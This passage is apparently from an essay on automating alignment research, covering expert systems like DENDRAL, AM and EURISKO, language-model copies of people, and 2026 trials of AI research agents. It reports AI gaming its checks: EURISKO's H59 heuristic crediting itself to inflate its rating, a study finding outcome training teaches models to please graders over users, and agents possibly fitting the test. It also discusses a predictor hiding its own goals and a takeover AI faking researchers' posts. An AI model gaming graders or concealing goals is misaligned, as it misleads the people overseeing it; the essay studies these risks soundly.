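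Gerd Graßhoff, who developed a rival model of Krebs's discovery, wanted a stricter test. In *The discovery of the urea cycle* (1998), he argues that an event helped to cause a discovery only if history would have gone differently without it. A model of Krebs should therefore also predict what he would have done if, for example, he had run out of ornithine. Nobody can check such a prediction for Krebs, but we could give a living researcher a different set of results and ask what they would do next.

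Other programs of the period did contribute new results. Valdes-Perez (1996), in *Computer science research on scientific discovery*, distinguishes programs that model how people make discoveries from programs that take part in current science, which can use methods no human could. His own program, MECHEM, searched systematically for the possible steps of a chemical reaction, and according to Darden it found pathways that chemists had missed. She explains that people tend to settle on one hypothesis before considering the alternatives, a habit that a faithful copy of a chemist would presumably share.

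This comparison is somewhat unfair to KEKADA, because its builders designed it to explain a past discovery, while Valdes-Perez designed MECHEM to make new ones. The comparison still shows that a program can help with research without reasoning as a researcher does.

### A language model of a philosopher

Language models make it much easier to copy an individual, because nobody has to write the rules. In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and two colleagues tried this with Daniel Dennett, who was known for his work on consciousness and free will. They fine-tuned GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, on Dennett's books and articles. They then asked Dennett and the model the same ten philosophical questions, collecting four of the model's answers to each question without picking the best ones.

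Twenty-five experts on Dennett's work tried to identify his answer among the five. They were right 51% of the time. Guessing would have given 20%, and the researchers had expected 80%. On two of the ten questions, the experts chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's own. Readers of philosophy blogs did about as well as the experts, while ordinary participants did little better than chance.

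One way to interpret the 51% is to imagine that an expert either recognises Dennett's answer or guesses at random. If *k* is the proportion of answers the expert recognises, then

$$k + \frac{1-k}{5} = 0.51$$

This gives a *k* of about 0.39, so the experts did as well as people who recognised Dennett's answer about four times in ten and guessed the rest of the time.

This was a striking result for a model this old, but the experts judged only whether a short answer could pass for Dennett's. An answer might use his vocabulary and jokes and still defend a position he would have rejected. The questions were also on subjects he had written about for decades, so the model could often reuse an argument he had already made.

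### Copies of a thousand people

A stricter test is whether a copy gives the same answers as the person. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, made copies of 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer talked to each person for about two hours about their life and opinions. The participants also filled in surveys, played economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they answered the same questions again, which showed how consistent their answers were.

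To make a copy, the researchers gave a language model the person's interview, survey answers or both, leaving out the answers it had to predict, and told it to imitate that person. The current version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5. The results below show how closely its copies matched people's answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes.

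| Method of prediction | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Copy based on age, sex, race and similar details | 60.4% |
| Copy based on answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| Copy based on the interview | 69.4% |
| Copy based on both | 72.8% |
| Smaller model given both and fine-tuned on other participants' answers | 75.2% |
| The participants themselves, two weeks later | 79.5% |

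The study's first version became known for a more impressive result, repeated in *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), that the copies predicted people's answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves reproduced them two weeks later. But giving everyone the most common answer, which requires no knowledge of the individual, already scores 75% by the same measure (59.3 divided by 79.5). It is fairer to say that the interview closed half the gap between this baseline and people's own consistency, and that the interview and survey together closed two thirds.

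The copies could also draw some of their answers directly from the interviews. Park and colleagues estimate that the interviews stated the answers to about one in ten survey questions and gave some basis for inferring the answers to another four in ten.

The extra information did not help with the economic games, in which players decided, for example, how much money to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the copies based on both sources were wrong by 0.29 on average. Predicting that everyone would make the average choice gave an error of 0.28, and the participants differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21. The copies tended to choose whatever earned the most money, which the real players often didn't.

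Earlier work on such copies, which researchers often call "digital twins", had found weaker agreement. In 2025 Tianyi Peng and colleagues compared people with their twins in 19 studies, many of which used new material. The twins matched people's answers with about 75% accuracy, but copies based only on demographic details did equally well. The correlation between the twins' answers and the people's was only about 0.2. Accuracy can be high despite this low correlation because people often give similar answers. A twin can be right most of the time by answering like a typical person, while capturing little of how the person it copies differs from others.

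Park and colleagues checked for this by comparing each copy with a generic simulation given no information about the person. Copies based on demographic details matched the generic simulation 75% of the time and the real person only 61% of the time. Copies based on interviews and surveys matched the generic simulation 64% of the time and the person 73% of the time. So with enough information, a model can capture some of what is particular to someone's opinions.

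Copying how a person reasons about a new problem is harder still, and neither the Dennett test nor the surveys measured it. Two researchers may both think that a test for deception is flawed but disagree about what to do next. So a copy that predicted all of a researcher's opinions might still plan different experiments. The economic games come closer to measuring it because they required decisions, but they took a few minutes and needed no expertise.

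Developers could test a copy of an alignment researcher by giving the copy and the researcher the same unfamiliar project. At each stage, both would see the same results and independently choose the next step. As in Park and colleagues' check, the developers should also ask an ordinary model and several other researchers to choose, because everyone would often choose the same obvious step.

### Recording researchers at work

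Since papers leave out most of the research process, some people have proposed that alignment researchers record themselves at work to provide better training data. The simplest source is the edit history of their documents. A model could learn to predict from a half-finished draft what the author would add or delete next, and it could learn from reviewers' comments how authors respond to criticism. Researchers could also record their messages, screens, keystrokes and meetings.

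The most ambitious version adds the researcher's spoken commentary to a screen recording. Neel Nanda, an alignment researcher who has recorded himself working on a small research problem, estimated that an hour of his normal work would take 10–20% longer if he narrated it. The commentary would miss steps that had become automatic, as any thinking aloud does, although the screen recording might reveal some of them.

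Recording also has drawbacks besides the time it takes. A leak could expose private conversations and unpublished research, some of it dangerous. Researchers might feel pressured to take part, and some would find constant recording intrusive. They may also be less willing to suggest half-formed ideas in meetings if they know the recordings will be kept.

A common objection is that alignment research has produced too little text to train on. In 2022 a commenter on an alignment forum estimated that the field's written research came to about 100 million tokens, compared with the roughly 5 billion tokens of worked problems that he thought had made Minerva, a Google model, good at mathematics. The field has grown since then, but the gap is probably still large. The fine-tuning data for IQuest-Q1 covered only command-line work, yet it contained about 2,900 times as many tokens as he estimated for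 all of alignment research.

Recording could add a lot of text. The interviews in Park and colleagues' study produced about 3,200 words an hour. If 100 researchers narrated their work at that rate for an hour a day, 220 days a year, they would produce about 71 million words a year, or roughly 95 million tokens, which is nearly as much as the commenter's estimate for the entire field.

The total amount of data may not be the main problem, however. Park and colleagues' interviews averaged only 6,491 words per person, and discarding 80% of each transcript reduced accuracy on the survey only from 69.4% to 67.1%. A strong model has already learned a great deal about people in training, so it needs only a little text to imitate one person's opinions. The commenter's other complaint is harder to answer. Minerva was trained on correct solutions to problems like the ones it had to solve, but only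 a small part of alignment research consists of clear and correct solutions, and recordings would mostly add examples of people trying to find them.

### The case for a safe imitator

Supporters of imitation see it as safer than training on outcomes. A model trained to earn reward may learn to get it in ways its developers never intended, such as writing a report that impresses a reviewer but is wrong. Training a model only to do what a researcher would do is less likely to teach it such tricks, since most researchers would not use them.

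This advantage is real but limited. Researchers also want to impress reviewers, and some exaggerate their results, so a good imitator would sometimes do the same. The argument also doesn't fully apply to models that have had outcome training, including the leading models of 2026.

Supporters concede that an imitator would probably level off at or below human ability, but argue that it could work much faster than a person and run in many copies. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, suggested making a system about as capable as its developers and running it at large scale. He hoped that automated researchers would eventually do thousands of years' worth of work every week.

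*Could We Automate AI Alignment Research?* examines how much work a developer would have to automate to get there. If AI does a fraction *p* of the work instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1-p}$$

Automating 90% of the work makes it 10 times as fast, and automating 99% makes it 100 times as fast. To do 1,000 years of work in a week, AI would have to do about 99.998% of it.

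The remaining human work would probably be checking. *Could We Automate AI Alignment Research?* gives the example of a paper that takes 100 hours to write and one hour to evaluate, which limits the gain to a factor of 100. At that rate, 1,000 years of full-time work would produce about 20,000 papers, and evaluating them within a week would take 500 people. An hour is also very little time to judge a paper on a fuzzy question. Copies of one researcher would tend to make the same mistakes, so agreement among them would help reviewers little.

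The reviewers could read only the most promising papers, but selection brings back some of the danger that imitation was supposed to avoid. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, warns that plans fail in subtle ways as developers move from simulating people to pushing harder for a result. He measures the push in bits. If the chance of success is *P*, making success certain takes

$$\log_2 \frac{1}{P}$$

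bits. This is one bit if the chance is already one half, but about 20 bits if it is one in a million.

Picking the best of 1,000 drafts supplies at most about 10 bits of selection. This is useful if the reviewers can recognise good research. But if they can recognise only research that looks good, they will tend to pick the draft that misleads them most, even though the model wrote none of the drafts to please them. So imitation is safest when people are already close to a solution and need little selection. Wentworth thinks researchers in the field are too confused to know how close they are.

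Using an AI researcher to solve alignment is also circular, because developers must first align the AI researcher. *Could We Automate AI Alignment Research?* argues that a human-level system with one well-defined job may be much easier to align than a superintelligent one. Early versions could then help align later ones. But if the first version were as hard to align as a superintelligent system, developers would have gained nothing.

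### A post from 2040

Wentworth accepts that simulating alignment researchers in a stable environment would be safe in theory, but he objects that a language model does something slightly different. Suppose a developer asks a model for a post that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano will publish in 2040. The developer wants to know what Christiano would write after many more years of undisturbed work, but the model predicts what text is likely to appear under his name and that date in the real world, where an AI may have taken over by then and be faking his posts.

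In other words, the developer wants a counterfactual and the model gives a conditional prediction. Suppose the model puts the chance of such a takeover at 30%, and expects equally many posts either way. Three posts in ten would then be fakes. Now suppose the developer asks for a post with a convincing solution to alignment, and that 1% of genuine posts would contain one, compared with 50% of fakes. The proportion of fakes among the convincing posts is

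$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.5}{0.3 \times 0.5 + 0.7 \times 0.01} \approx 0.96$$

These numbers are invented, but they show why asking for a better answer can make the problem worse. If people are unlikely to find a solution and a hostile AI could easily write something that looks like one, a convincing solution is evidence that the AI wrote it.

Developers could avoid most of this problem by asking the model what Christiano would write next week. This would also require less extrapolation than asking what he would write in 2040, since nobody has any record of how he will think then. But a week's work adds little, so to get years of progress, developers would have to feed each week's output back into the model, and its errors could then build up as they did in the flight clones.

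The problem is also less direct for today's AI assistants, because developers have trained them to carry out requests and not just to continue documents. A user can ask one to work on a problem without mentioning 2040. But much of that further training rewards the model for results or approval, so a developer who avoids Wentworth's objection this way also gives up part of the safety argument for imitation.

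Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, is more hopeful about models that only predict. He thinks they can be very capable without having goals of their own, but he worries that developers might not be able to tell whether they had built one. Training might instead produce a model that has its own goals and predicts text accurately because doing so currently serves those goals. Both models would have the same low loss on the training data, and the difference might appear only later, when the model with goals had an opportunity to act on them.

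### Whether to copy people at all

Christiano himself has written both for and against mimicry. In its favour, he argues that a machine that predicts what its user would do in its place, and then does it, is simple and seems safe. In *Against Mimicry*, he objects that the machine may have different abilities from the user, so what works for the user may not work for the machine.

An experienced researcher might skip a routine check because she would notice at a glance if a graph looked wrong. A model that learned to skip the check but could not read the graph as well would miss errors that she would catch. It would do better to work in a way that suited its own abilities, even if no researcher worked that way. In *Mimicry and Meeting Halfway*, Christiano suggested a compromise in which people adapt their demonstrations to what the machine can do. In this example, the researcher would run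 the check and record the result, even though she did not need to.

Wentworth also doubts that copying people is the best way to automate research. He compares it to building a thermometer that imitates a person dipping a finger in water and describing how hot it feels. An ordinary thermometer is far more useful. Its value comes from the discovery that one number, temperature, predicts many things, including which of two objects will warm up when they touch. He would rather study a bottleneck in research until people understand it well, at which point automating it should be fairly easy.

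Alignment researchers often read a model's output to judge whether the model is being deceptive. Developers could train a second model to imitate these judgements and run it on millions of conversations, but it would probably miss the kinds of deception that the researchers miss. A reliable measurement of deception inside the first model would be much more useful.

However, nobody yet knows what to measure, and finding out is the sort of conceptual work that people hope to automate. Systems that imitate researchers could still speed up the search by taking over coding and routine experiments, where mistakes are easier to catch. Finding the right quantity would probably require noticing a pattern that earlier researchers had overlooked, and recordings of those researchers would not show anyone noticing it.

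## Going beyond human examples with feedback from outcomes

A program can find patterns that its source experts overlooked if it can propose its own ideas and check them against results. Some expert-system builders tried this in the 1970s. Their programs found useful rules that no expert had stated, but people still had to supply the terms used in those rules.

### Meta-DENDRAL

DENDRAL was a program that worked out the structure of molecules from mass spectrometry data. Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues (1993), in *DENDRAL*, trace it to 1965. Edward Feigenbaum was looking for a scientific problem on which to study how people form hypotheses from data, and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg suggested working out molecular structures. Lederberg was helping to plan a search for life on Mars and wanted a way to identify unfamiliar chemicals there. Chemists at Stanford then worked with Bruce Buchanan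 almost daily to express as rules what they knew about how molecules break apart.

This was slow, and for some families of molecules the chemists had no general rules to give. Buchanan and his colleagues therefore wrote Meta-DENDRAL, which looked for rules in the spectra of molecules whose structures chemists already knew. Buchanan and Tom Mitchell described how it worked in *Model-Directed Learning of Production Rules* (1978).

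The program first listed the ways each molecule could have broken to produce each peak in its spectrum. Chemists' assumptions, such as that double bonds do not break, kept the list manageable. The program then searched for general rules, starting from the rule that any bond may break and adding conditions one at a time, such as the type of a neighbouring atom. It kept a more specific rule only if the rule predicted fewer breaks per molecule and still applied to at least half of the molecules.

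Up to this point, the program had counted only the peaks that a rule explained. It next looked for peaks that a rule predicted but that did not appear, and gave each rule the score

$$I \times (P + U - 2N)$$

Here *P* is the number of peaks the rule predicts correctly, *U* is the number of those that no other rule predicts, and *N* is the number of false predictions. *I* is the average intensity of the correctly predicted peaks. A rule with 20 correct predictions, 5 of them unique, and 4 false ones scores 17 times *I*. The program used these scores to drop redundant rules. It also merged similar rules and adjusted their conditions to remove false predictions.

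Meta-DENDRAL first rediscovered rules that chemists already knew. It then found new rules for three related families of steroids, the mono-, di- and triketoandrostanes, and the group published them in the *Journal of the American Chemical Society* in 1976. Interviews with experts could not have produced these rules, because the experts did not know them.

The program still relied on chemists for the features it could use in its rules. It combined these features in new ways but could not invent new ones. It also worked under the assumption that double bonds don't break. If they did break in some family of molecules, the program could not have found the rule until a chemist removed that assumption.

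### Why AM worked and why it ran out

Douglas Lenat, who later started Cyc, wrote a much more open-ended program for his doctorate at Stanford. The program, AM, was finished in 1976 and had no particular problem to solve. It began with basic ideas from set theory and about 250 heuristics for modifying concepts, finding examples of them and rating how interesting they were. *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* (Lenat, 1977) reported that AM rediscovered hundreds of common concepts in one hour, including the natural numbers and arithmetic. It also found the theorem that every number has a unique factorisation into primes.

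*Discovery Systems* (Haase, 1987) describes how AM arrived at prime numbers. When some, but not most, examples of one concept also belonged to another, one of AM's heuristics made the overlap into a new concept. AM found that some factorisations were pairs, defined a category for them, and identified the numbers that factored in this way, which were the primes. It then restricted addition to primes and found that the results were the even numbers, which led it to Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

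AM later stalled. In *Evaluating AM* (1978), Lenat judged that most of its other concepts were either already known or worthless. He thought at first that AM had run out of suitable heuristics, because those that worked for sets were less useful in the new fields it reached. To remedy this, he began a second program, EURISKO, that let heuristics modify one another, but the modified heuristics were almost always useless.

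In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), Lenat and Brown used this failure to explain AM's earlier success. They concluded that how AM represented its ideas had mattered far more than they had realised. AM stored each concept as a short piece of code in Lisp, a programming language with close ties to mathematics. Small changes to this code often produced another meaningful concept. For example, AM had a definition of a set whose members are all sets. Replacing "set" with "list" turned it into a definition of a list whose members are all lists.

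AM was in effect searching through short Lisp programs, many of which happened to be good mathematics. As it built new concepts out of old ones, its definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page. Most small changes to a long program break it, so AM found fewer and fewer useful concepts. The heuristics were even longer, and some of their conditions ran to more than a page.

Haase offered a somewhat different explanation. He argued that a discovery program keeps going only if it can use its new concepts to build further ones. AM had reached numbers by replacing every item in a list with the same symbol, which made all lists of equal length identical. Lenat recognised these lists as numbers and named them. But the procedure worked by comparing differences in the structure of lists, and its output no longer had the kind of structure this required, so AM used it only once.

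Both explanations could be right. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a methodological failure for AI because nobody had run follow-up experiments to establish the causes of its successes and failures. In 1984, Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna questioned whether the published descriptions of AM matched what the program did. Still, in both Lenat's and Haase's explanations, AM's progress depended on a representation that a person had chosen, and AM could not replace it when it stopped working.

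### EURISKO and the trillion-credit fleet

*EURISKO* (1983) describes how Lenat got the heuristics to improve by dividing each one into many small labelled parts, such as a test of its relevance or an instruction for defining a new concept. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, and small changes began to produce useful rules again.

EURISKO's best-known success was in a war game called Traveller. Players in its national tournament spent a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of spaceships, following more than 100 pages of rules. EURISKO started with a fleet of 20 large ships, close to the one the game's makers had found best using their own computer model. It then ran simulated battles between fleets, compared the winner with the loser, and turned the differences into new design rules.

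The resulting fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. Most of its human opponents had about 20 big ships. In a typical first exchange of fire, EURISKO's fleet lost 15 ships and the opponent lost 5, but after four exchanges the opponent had one ship left and EURISKO had 46. The fleet won the 1981 tournament, although nobody connected with the program had ever played the game. The organisers changed the rules, and EURISKO won again in 1982 with a fleet of fast ships that had no armour.

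Lenat gave himself 60% of the credit for the victory and EURISKO 40%. During 1,300 hours of computing, he checked the results about every 12 hours, removing rules he thought were bad and rewarding ones he liked. But he credited EURISKO with all the innovative designs, and he thought its lack of common sense helped. Human designers copied what works in real navies, whereas EURISKO had few preconceptions.

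Many of EURISKO's discoveries were loopholes in the rules. A hit on a ship's crew reduced their number to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, which was still enough. This was a good way to win the tournament but would be useless in a real navy. Lenat also noted that a program that experiments in a simulation built on Newton's physics might discover Newton's laws but could not discover Einstein's.

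EURISKO did less well in subjects people had already studied closely, such as set theory and number theory, where it found no powerful new heuristics. In three-dimensional computer chip design, then a young field, it found a compact device that carried out two logical operations at once. Lenat concluded that automated discovery suits fields people have barely explored and in which a program can run its own experiments. Alignment research is fairly new, but a program cannot run its own experiments on many of the field's most important questions.

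### Go without human games

The board game Go fully meets the second condition, because a program can play millions of games against itself and the rules determine who won. DeepMind's AlphaGo still began by imitating people. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (2016), David Silver and colleagues trained a network on about 30 million positions from people's games until it predicted the next move 57% of the time. They then improved a copy of the network through self-play, and this copy beat the original in more than 80% of games. AlphaGo later beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one.

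Human examples still helped AlphaGo choose its moves. It searched ahead from promising candidates, and the search worked better when those candidates came from the network that imitated people than when they came from the self-play network. Silver and colleagues thought this was because people consider a varied set of good moves, while the self-play network concentrated on a single best one.

AlphaGo Zero, which Silver and colleagues described in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), used no human games. It started with random moves. For each position, its network gives a probability *p* to every legal move and an estimate *v* of who will win. A search then tries out many continuations and produces a better set of probabilities, π. Leaving out a small term that keeps the network's weights from growing too large, training minimises

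$$(z-v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a$$

The first part compares the estimate with the actual result *z*, which is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The second part, a sum over the possible moves *a*, is essentially the imitation loss used for language models, except that the network copies its own search instead of a person. As the network improves, the search improves too, which gives the network a better player to copy. After three days and 4.9 million games of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee.

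Silver and colleagues also trained a network with AlphaGo Zero's design on human games. It predicted professional players' moves better than AlphaGo Zero's network did, but it played worse, and AlphaGo Zero overtook it within 24 hours of training. Once a program is better than people, how well it predicts them is no longer a good measure of its ability.

This experiment compared imitation with outcome training, so it does not prove that human games would have harmed a program that later trained by self-play. Human examples can help when a reward is also available. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) describes a program that learns from its own rewards and from the situations an expert passed through. The program relies less on the expert when it estimates that it can do better alone. It scored up to 130%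 higher than a standard program that learned from rewards alone.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek applied a similar idea to language models. It started with a pretrained model and skipped the usual fine-tuning on worked solutions. Instead, it rewarded the model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for correct final answers and for putting its reasoning and answer in the right format. DeepSeek's researchers argued that human examples of reasoning might limit what a model explores.

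According to the *Nature* version of their paper, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its solutions grew longer, and it increasingly rechecked earlier steps, although nobody had given it demonstrations of this. Its solutions also mixed languages and were hard to read. To avoid these problems in a second model, DeepSeek-R1, the researchers first trained it on thousands of readable examples before outcome training.

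The name suggests a closer parallel with AlphaGo Zero than there is. R1-Zero had already learned from an enormous amount of human text, including plenty of mathematics. Its training also depended on that knowledge. The model made 16 attempts at each problem, and training adjusted each attempt's probability according to its relative reward:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

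Here *r*ᵢ is the reward for attempt *i*, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over all 16 attempts. Ignoring the reward for format, suppose one attempt is right and earns 1, while the others earn 0. The correct attempt gets a value of about 3.9, which makes it more likely in future, and each wrong one gets about −0.26. If all 16 are wrong, they earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. When a model has a one in 1,000 chance of solving a problem on each attempt, only about 1.6% of groups of 16 contain a correct attempt. By contrast, a Go program that starts by playing at random can always learn something from self-play, because every game has a winner.

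### New abilities or better odds

If outcome training can reward only what a model already sometimes does, it may not add any abilities. Yue and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They compared models before and after outcome training by giving them many attempts at each problem and counting it as solved if any attempt was right. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

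$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving each of two test problems before training. Afterwards it always solves the first and never solves the second. Its average score on a single attempt has risen from 10% to 50%. But with 100 attempts at each problem, the original model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained one would still solve only the first.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the originals overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one set of problems, the original model led by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. They concluded that the training they studied mostly made existing solutions more likely. Imitating a stronger model, however, did add solutions that the original could not find.

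Several groups disagreed. Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, pointed out that a model can reach a correct answer through bad reasoning. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would have about a 12% chance of finding the answer at least once in 128 attempts. When they also required the reasoning to be correct, the trained models kept their lead.

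*ProRL* (Liu et al., 2025) trained a small model for much longer and on more varied tasks. The model learned to solve some tasks that the original model had failed no matter how many attempts it made. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan et al., 2025) taught a model some invented operations on strings of letters. Outcome training on problems that combined two operations helped the model with longer combinations it had never practised, whereas imitating correct solutions to the same problems did not. This is a simple case of skill generalisation, which had been hard to get from imitation.

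The difference between a new ability and better odds matters less for long tasks. Suppose a proof needs ten steps and a model has a 10% chance of getting each one right. It will find the whole proof once in ten billion attempts on average. If training raises the chance for each step to 90%, it will succeed about 35% of the time. The original model could already produce every step, but nobody could have obtained the whole proof from it in practice.

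By autumn 2026 AI systems were proving theorems that no human expert had been able to prove. On October 6 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture and a version for the proof checker Lean. The result implies that, for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximate methods is NP-hard, so almost certainly no fast general method can do it. Scott Aaronson, in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), reports that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction.

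Another result surprised many experts. In November OpenAI released a proof that the number of operations needed to multiply two large *n*-by-*n* matrices grows with an exponent of 9/4, as Andreas Maier reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026). Many of the researchers who had spent decades looking for faster methods thought the number could come close to *n*², so a majority vote among them might well have given the wrong answer.

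These proofs show that a system which starts by learning from people can go beyond what people know. They don't show how much of this success came from outcome training and how much from pretraining or from making many attempts. Mathematics is a favourable case, because a checker can confirm a correct proof even if no expert would have thought of it.

### Can imitation teach a model to keep learning?

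People made progress in mathematics for centuries without proof checkers. In March 2026, the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes argued that they did so by a kind of learning that models cannot acquire through imitation. He thinks a model can imitate what a person does at a given stage, but not how that person improves over months or years.

Byrnes's main example is a network that learns the video game Breakout by trial and error, changing its weights (its adjustable numbers) over a million steps. A second model, of the type used for language models, is trained to predict each move the first network makes during this process, and its developers then freeze its weights. He thinks the second model could imitate the player at the stages it was trained on, but would not keep improving over the next ten million moves as the player would. To keep improving, it would have to reproduce millions of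 changes to another network's weights using only the temporary calculations it makes as it runs. An ideal predictor with unlimited computing power could find the player's learning method and run it, but no real model comes close.

Byrnes makes the same argument about people. A model might imitate Joe today, or Joe after a month of studying a new branch of mathematics, but not the month of study itself, at least not in a way that would carry over to someone who spends years creating a new field. He proposes removing all trace of linear algebra from a model's training data, then giving the trained model textbooks on the subject. He predicts that it could not build on them, because each idea depends on several others and the model has only a fixed number of layers to make sense of those ideas before it produces its next token.

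Some commenters replied that a model can write notes to itself. After working out what a matrix is, it could write an explanation that it could easily use later, and outcome training could teach it to write better ones. Byrnes answered that such notes are just another textbook, which the model would have to read with the same unchanged weights. A human student's notes are useful because the student's brain has changed as well.

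Another commenter thought Byrnes had blamed the wrong thing. If the problem is a fixed number of layers, it comes from the model's design, so it would apply to a frozen model however it was trained. This correction seems fair, and it means that outcome training has the advantage only while it continues to change the weights.

The discussion also covered experiments in which models trained on records of a learner's progress seemed to have learned how to learn. Byrnes suspected that they had only picked up the learner's final strategy. He suggested stopping the records before the learner reached its best performance and checking whether the imitator went further. One commenter built a small network of a different type that imitated a method for choosing between options with unknown payoffs. Although the network had seen only 50 steps at a time, it kept learning until the hundredth. This task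 is much simpler than imitating a scientist, but the result shows that a model trained to imitate a learner can sometimes keep learning beyond the number of steps it saw in training.

Byrnes made a narrow claim. He accepted that language models might copy what people learn in about a minute, and he did not argue that they are weak or could never lead to superintelligence. He also left open how much of the leading models' ability comes from imitation. Part of his evidence was that mathematicians had not seen language models produce useful new concepts, which the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture makes less convincing. However, inventing a construction within an established field is different from mastering a whole field absent from the training data. Nobody had tried the linear algebra experiment when he proposed it.

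Developers could also let a model learn continually by retraining it on its own successful work. Byrnes would not call this imitation, because the improvement would come from whatever process selects the work and updates the weights. So even if an imitator of alignment researchers would be safe, the safety of a model retrained this way would also depend on the criteria used to judge which work is successful.

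### Learning what the checker measures

Lenat ran into this problem with EURISKO, which rated its own heuristics by how useful they had been. One new heuristic, H59, quickly reached a rating of 999, nearly the highest possible, and at first he could not understand why. Whenever the program made a valuable conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. The heuristics could change any part of EURISKO's code, including any safeguard he added, so he eventually moved some of the code into a protected section. Repeated modification and a flawed rating were enough to produce H59 without any plan to cheat.

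A language model can go further, because it can learn about the grading process and work out what will score well. Højmark and colleagues (July 2026) tested for this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception. Graders usually reward what users want, so a model that tries to please its grader behaves like one that serves its users. The researchers therefore taught models that the grader rewarded one thing and the users or developers wanted another.

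They did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of an outcome-training run that included no safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more often than earlier ones. The result comes from only one run, and safety training might have reduced the effect, but it suggests that outcome training can teach a general habit of pleasing the grader as well as the skills the grader was supposed to measure. Such a habit would be useful on every task, while most skills help with only some.

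How much harm this does depends on the checker. A model that optimises only for passing Lean's checks still has to produce a valid proof, although people must check that the formal statement is the one they meant. An automated researcher that optimises a safety benchmark can more easily raise its score without making anything safer. On fuzzy questions, where the checker is a human reviewer or a model trained to predict one, the surest way to earn reward may be to write what reviewers already believe. Outcome training would then bring back the source experts' shared errors, and the model would also have learned to argue for them persuasively.

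## What tests of automated alignment research show

In 2026 several groups tested AI agents on alignment research. Some gave the agents a problem with an automatic score and let them search for methods that raised it. Others asked models to judge research proposals or guess which experiments researchers had run, and could grade the answers only against what people had preferred or done. The agents did very well when they could use a score to see what worked, but models did much worse at matching researchers' judgement.

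These groups used leading models, which are trained on outcomes as well as by imitation, rather than models trained purely to imitate alignment researchers. Their experiments therefore test the lessons of expert systems only indirectly, but they do show which parts of the work are easy for a model trained on most of the field's published work.

### A student that knows more than its teacher

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues (April 2026), reported an experiment on a problem developers may face with very capable AI. If a model knows more than the people training it, it has to learn from a teacher who is often wrong. The researchers used a small language model as the teacher and a larger one as the student. In the main task, the teacher labelled which of two chatbot replies was better, and the student had to learn from these labels without seeing the correct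 answers.

The score was the performance gap recovered:

$$\frac{s-w}{c-w}$$

Here *w* is the weak teacher's accuracy, *s* is the student's, and *c* is the accuracy the student reaches when it trains on correct answers. For example, if the teacher is right 60% of the time and the student reaches 75% when it could have reached 80%, the student has recovered 0.75 of the gap.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents then worked for five days, or about 800 hours combined, proposing ideas, running experiments and sharing their findings and code. Their best method recovered 0.97, at a total cost of about $18,000. However, the researchers had far less total working time and were tuning known methods. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so some of their improvement could have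 come from fitting the test.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports how the agents' methods performed on new tasks. The best method recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, about twice the human baseline for coding. Another leading method recovered 0.75 in mathematics but made coding performance worse. When the researchers tried one of the agents' top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, they found no significant improvement. They think this was partly because they used a simple method to extract the model's preferences. But they also concluded that the agents tended to exploit features of the particular models and data they were given. This tendency is a mild form of the brittleness found in expert systems.

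The nine agents had each started in a different, deliberately vague direction, such as using tools that examine a model's inner workings. Without these directions, agents soon settled on a few similar ideas. They still recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the people had, but they progressed more slowly than the agents with directions and recovered less in the end. In smaller trials, more detailed guidance made agents do worse, whether it was a fixed workflow they had to follow or specific starting ideas that Claude had written beforehand. The vague directions contained little advice about what would work, so they seem to have helped by getting the agents to explore different ideas.

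Anthropic suggests that a large volume of ideas might make up for a lack of research taste. That is plausible here because each training run took less than two hours, so a bad idea wasted little time. It would be much less plausible for a project where it takes months to find out that an idea doesn't work.

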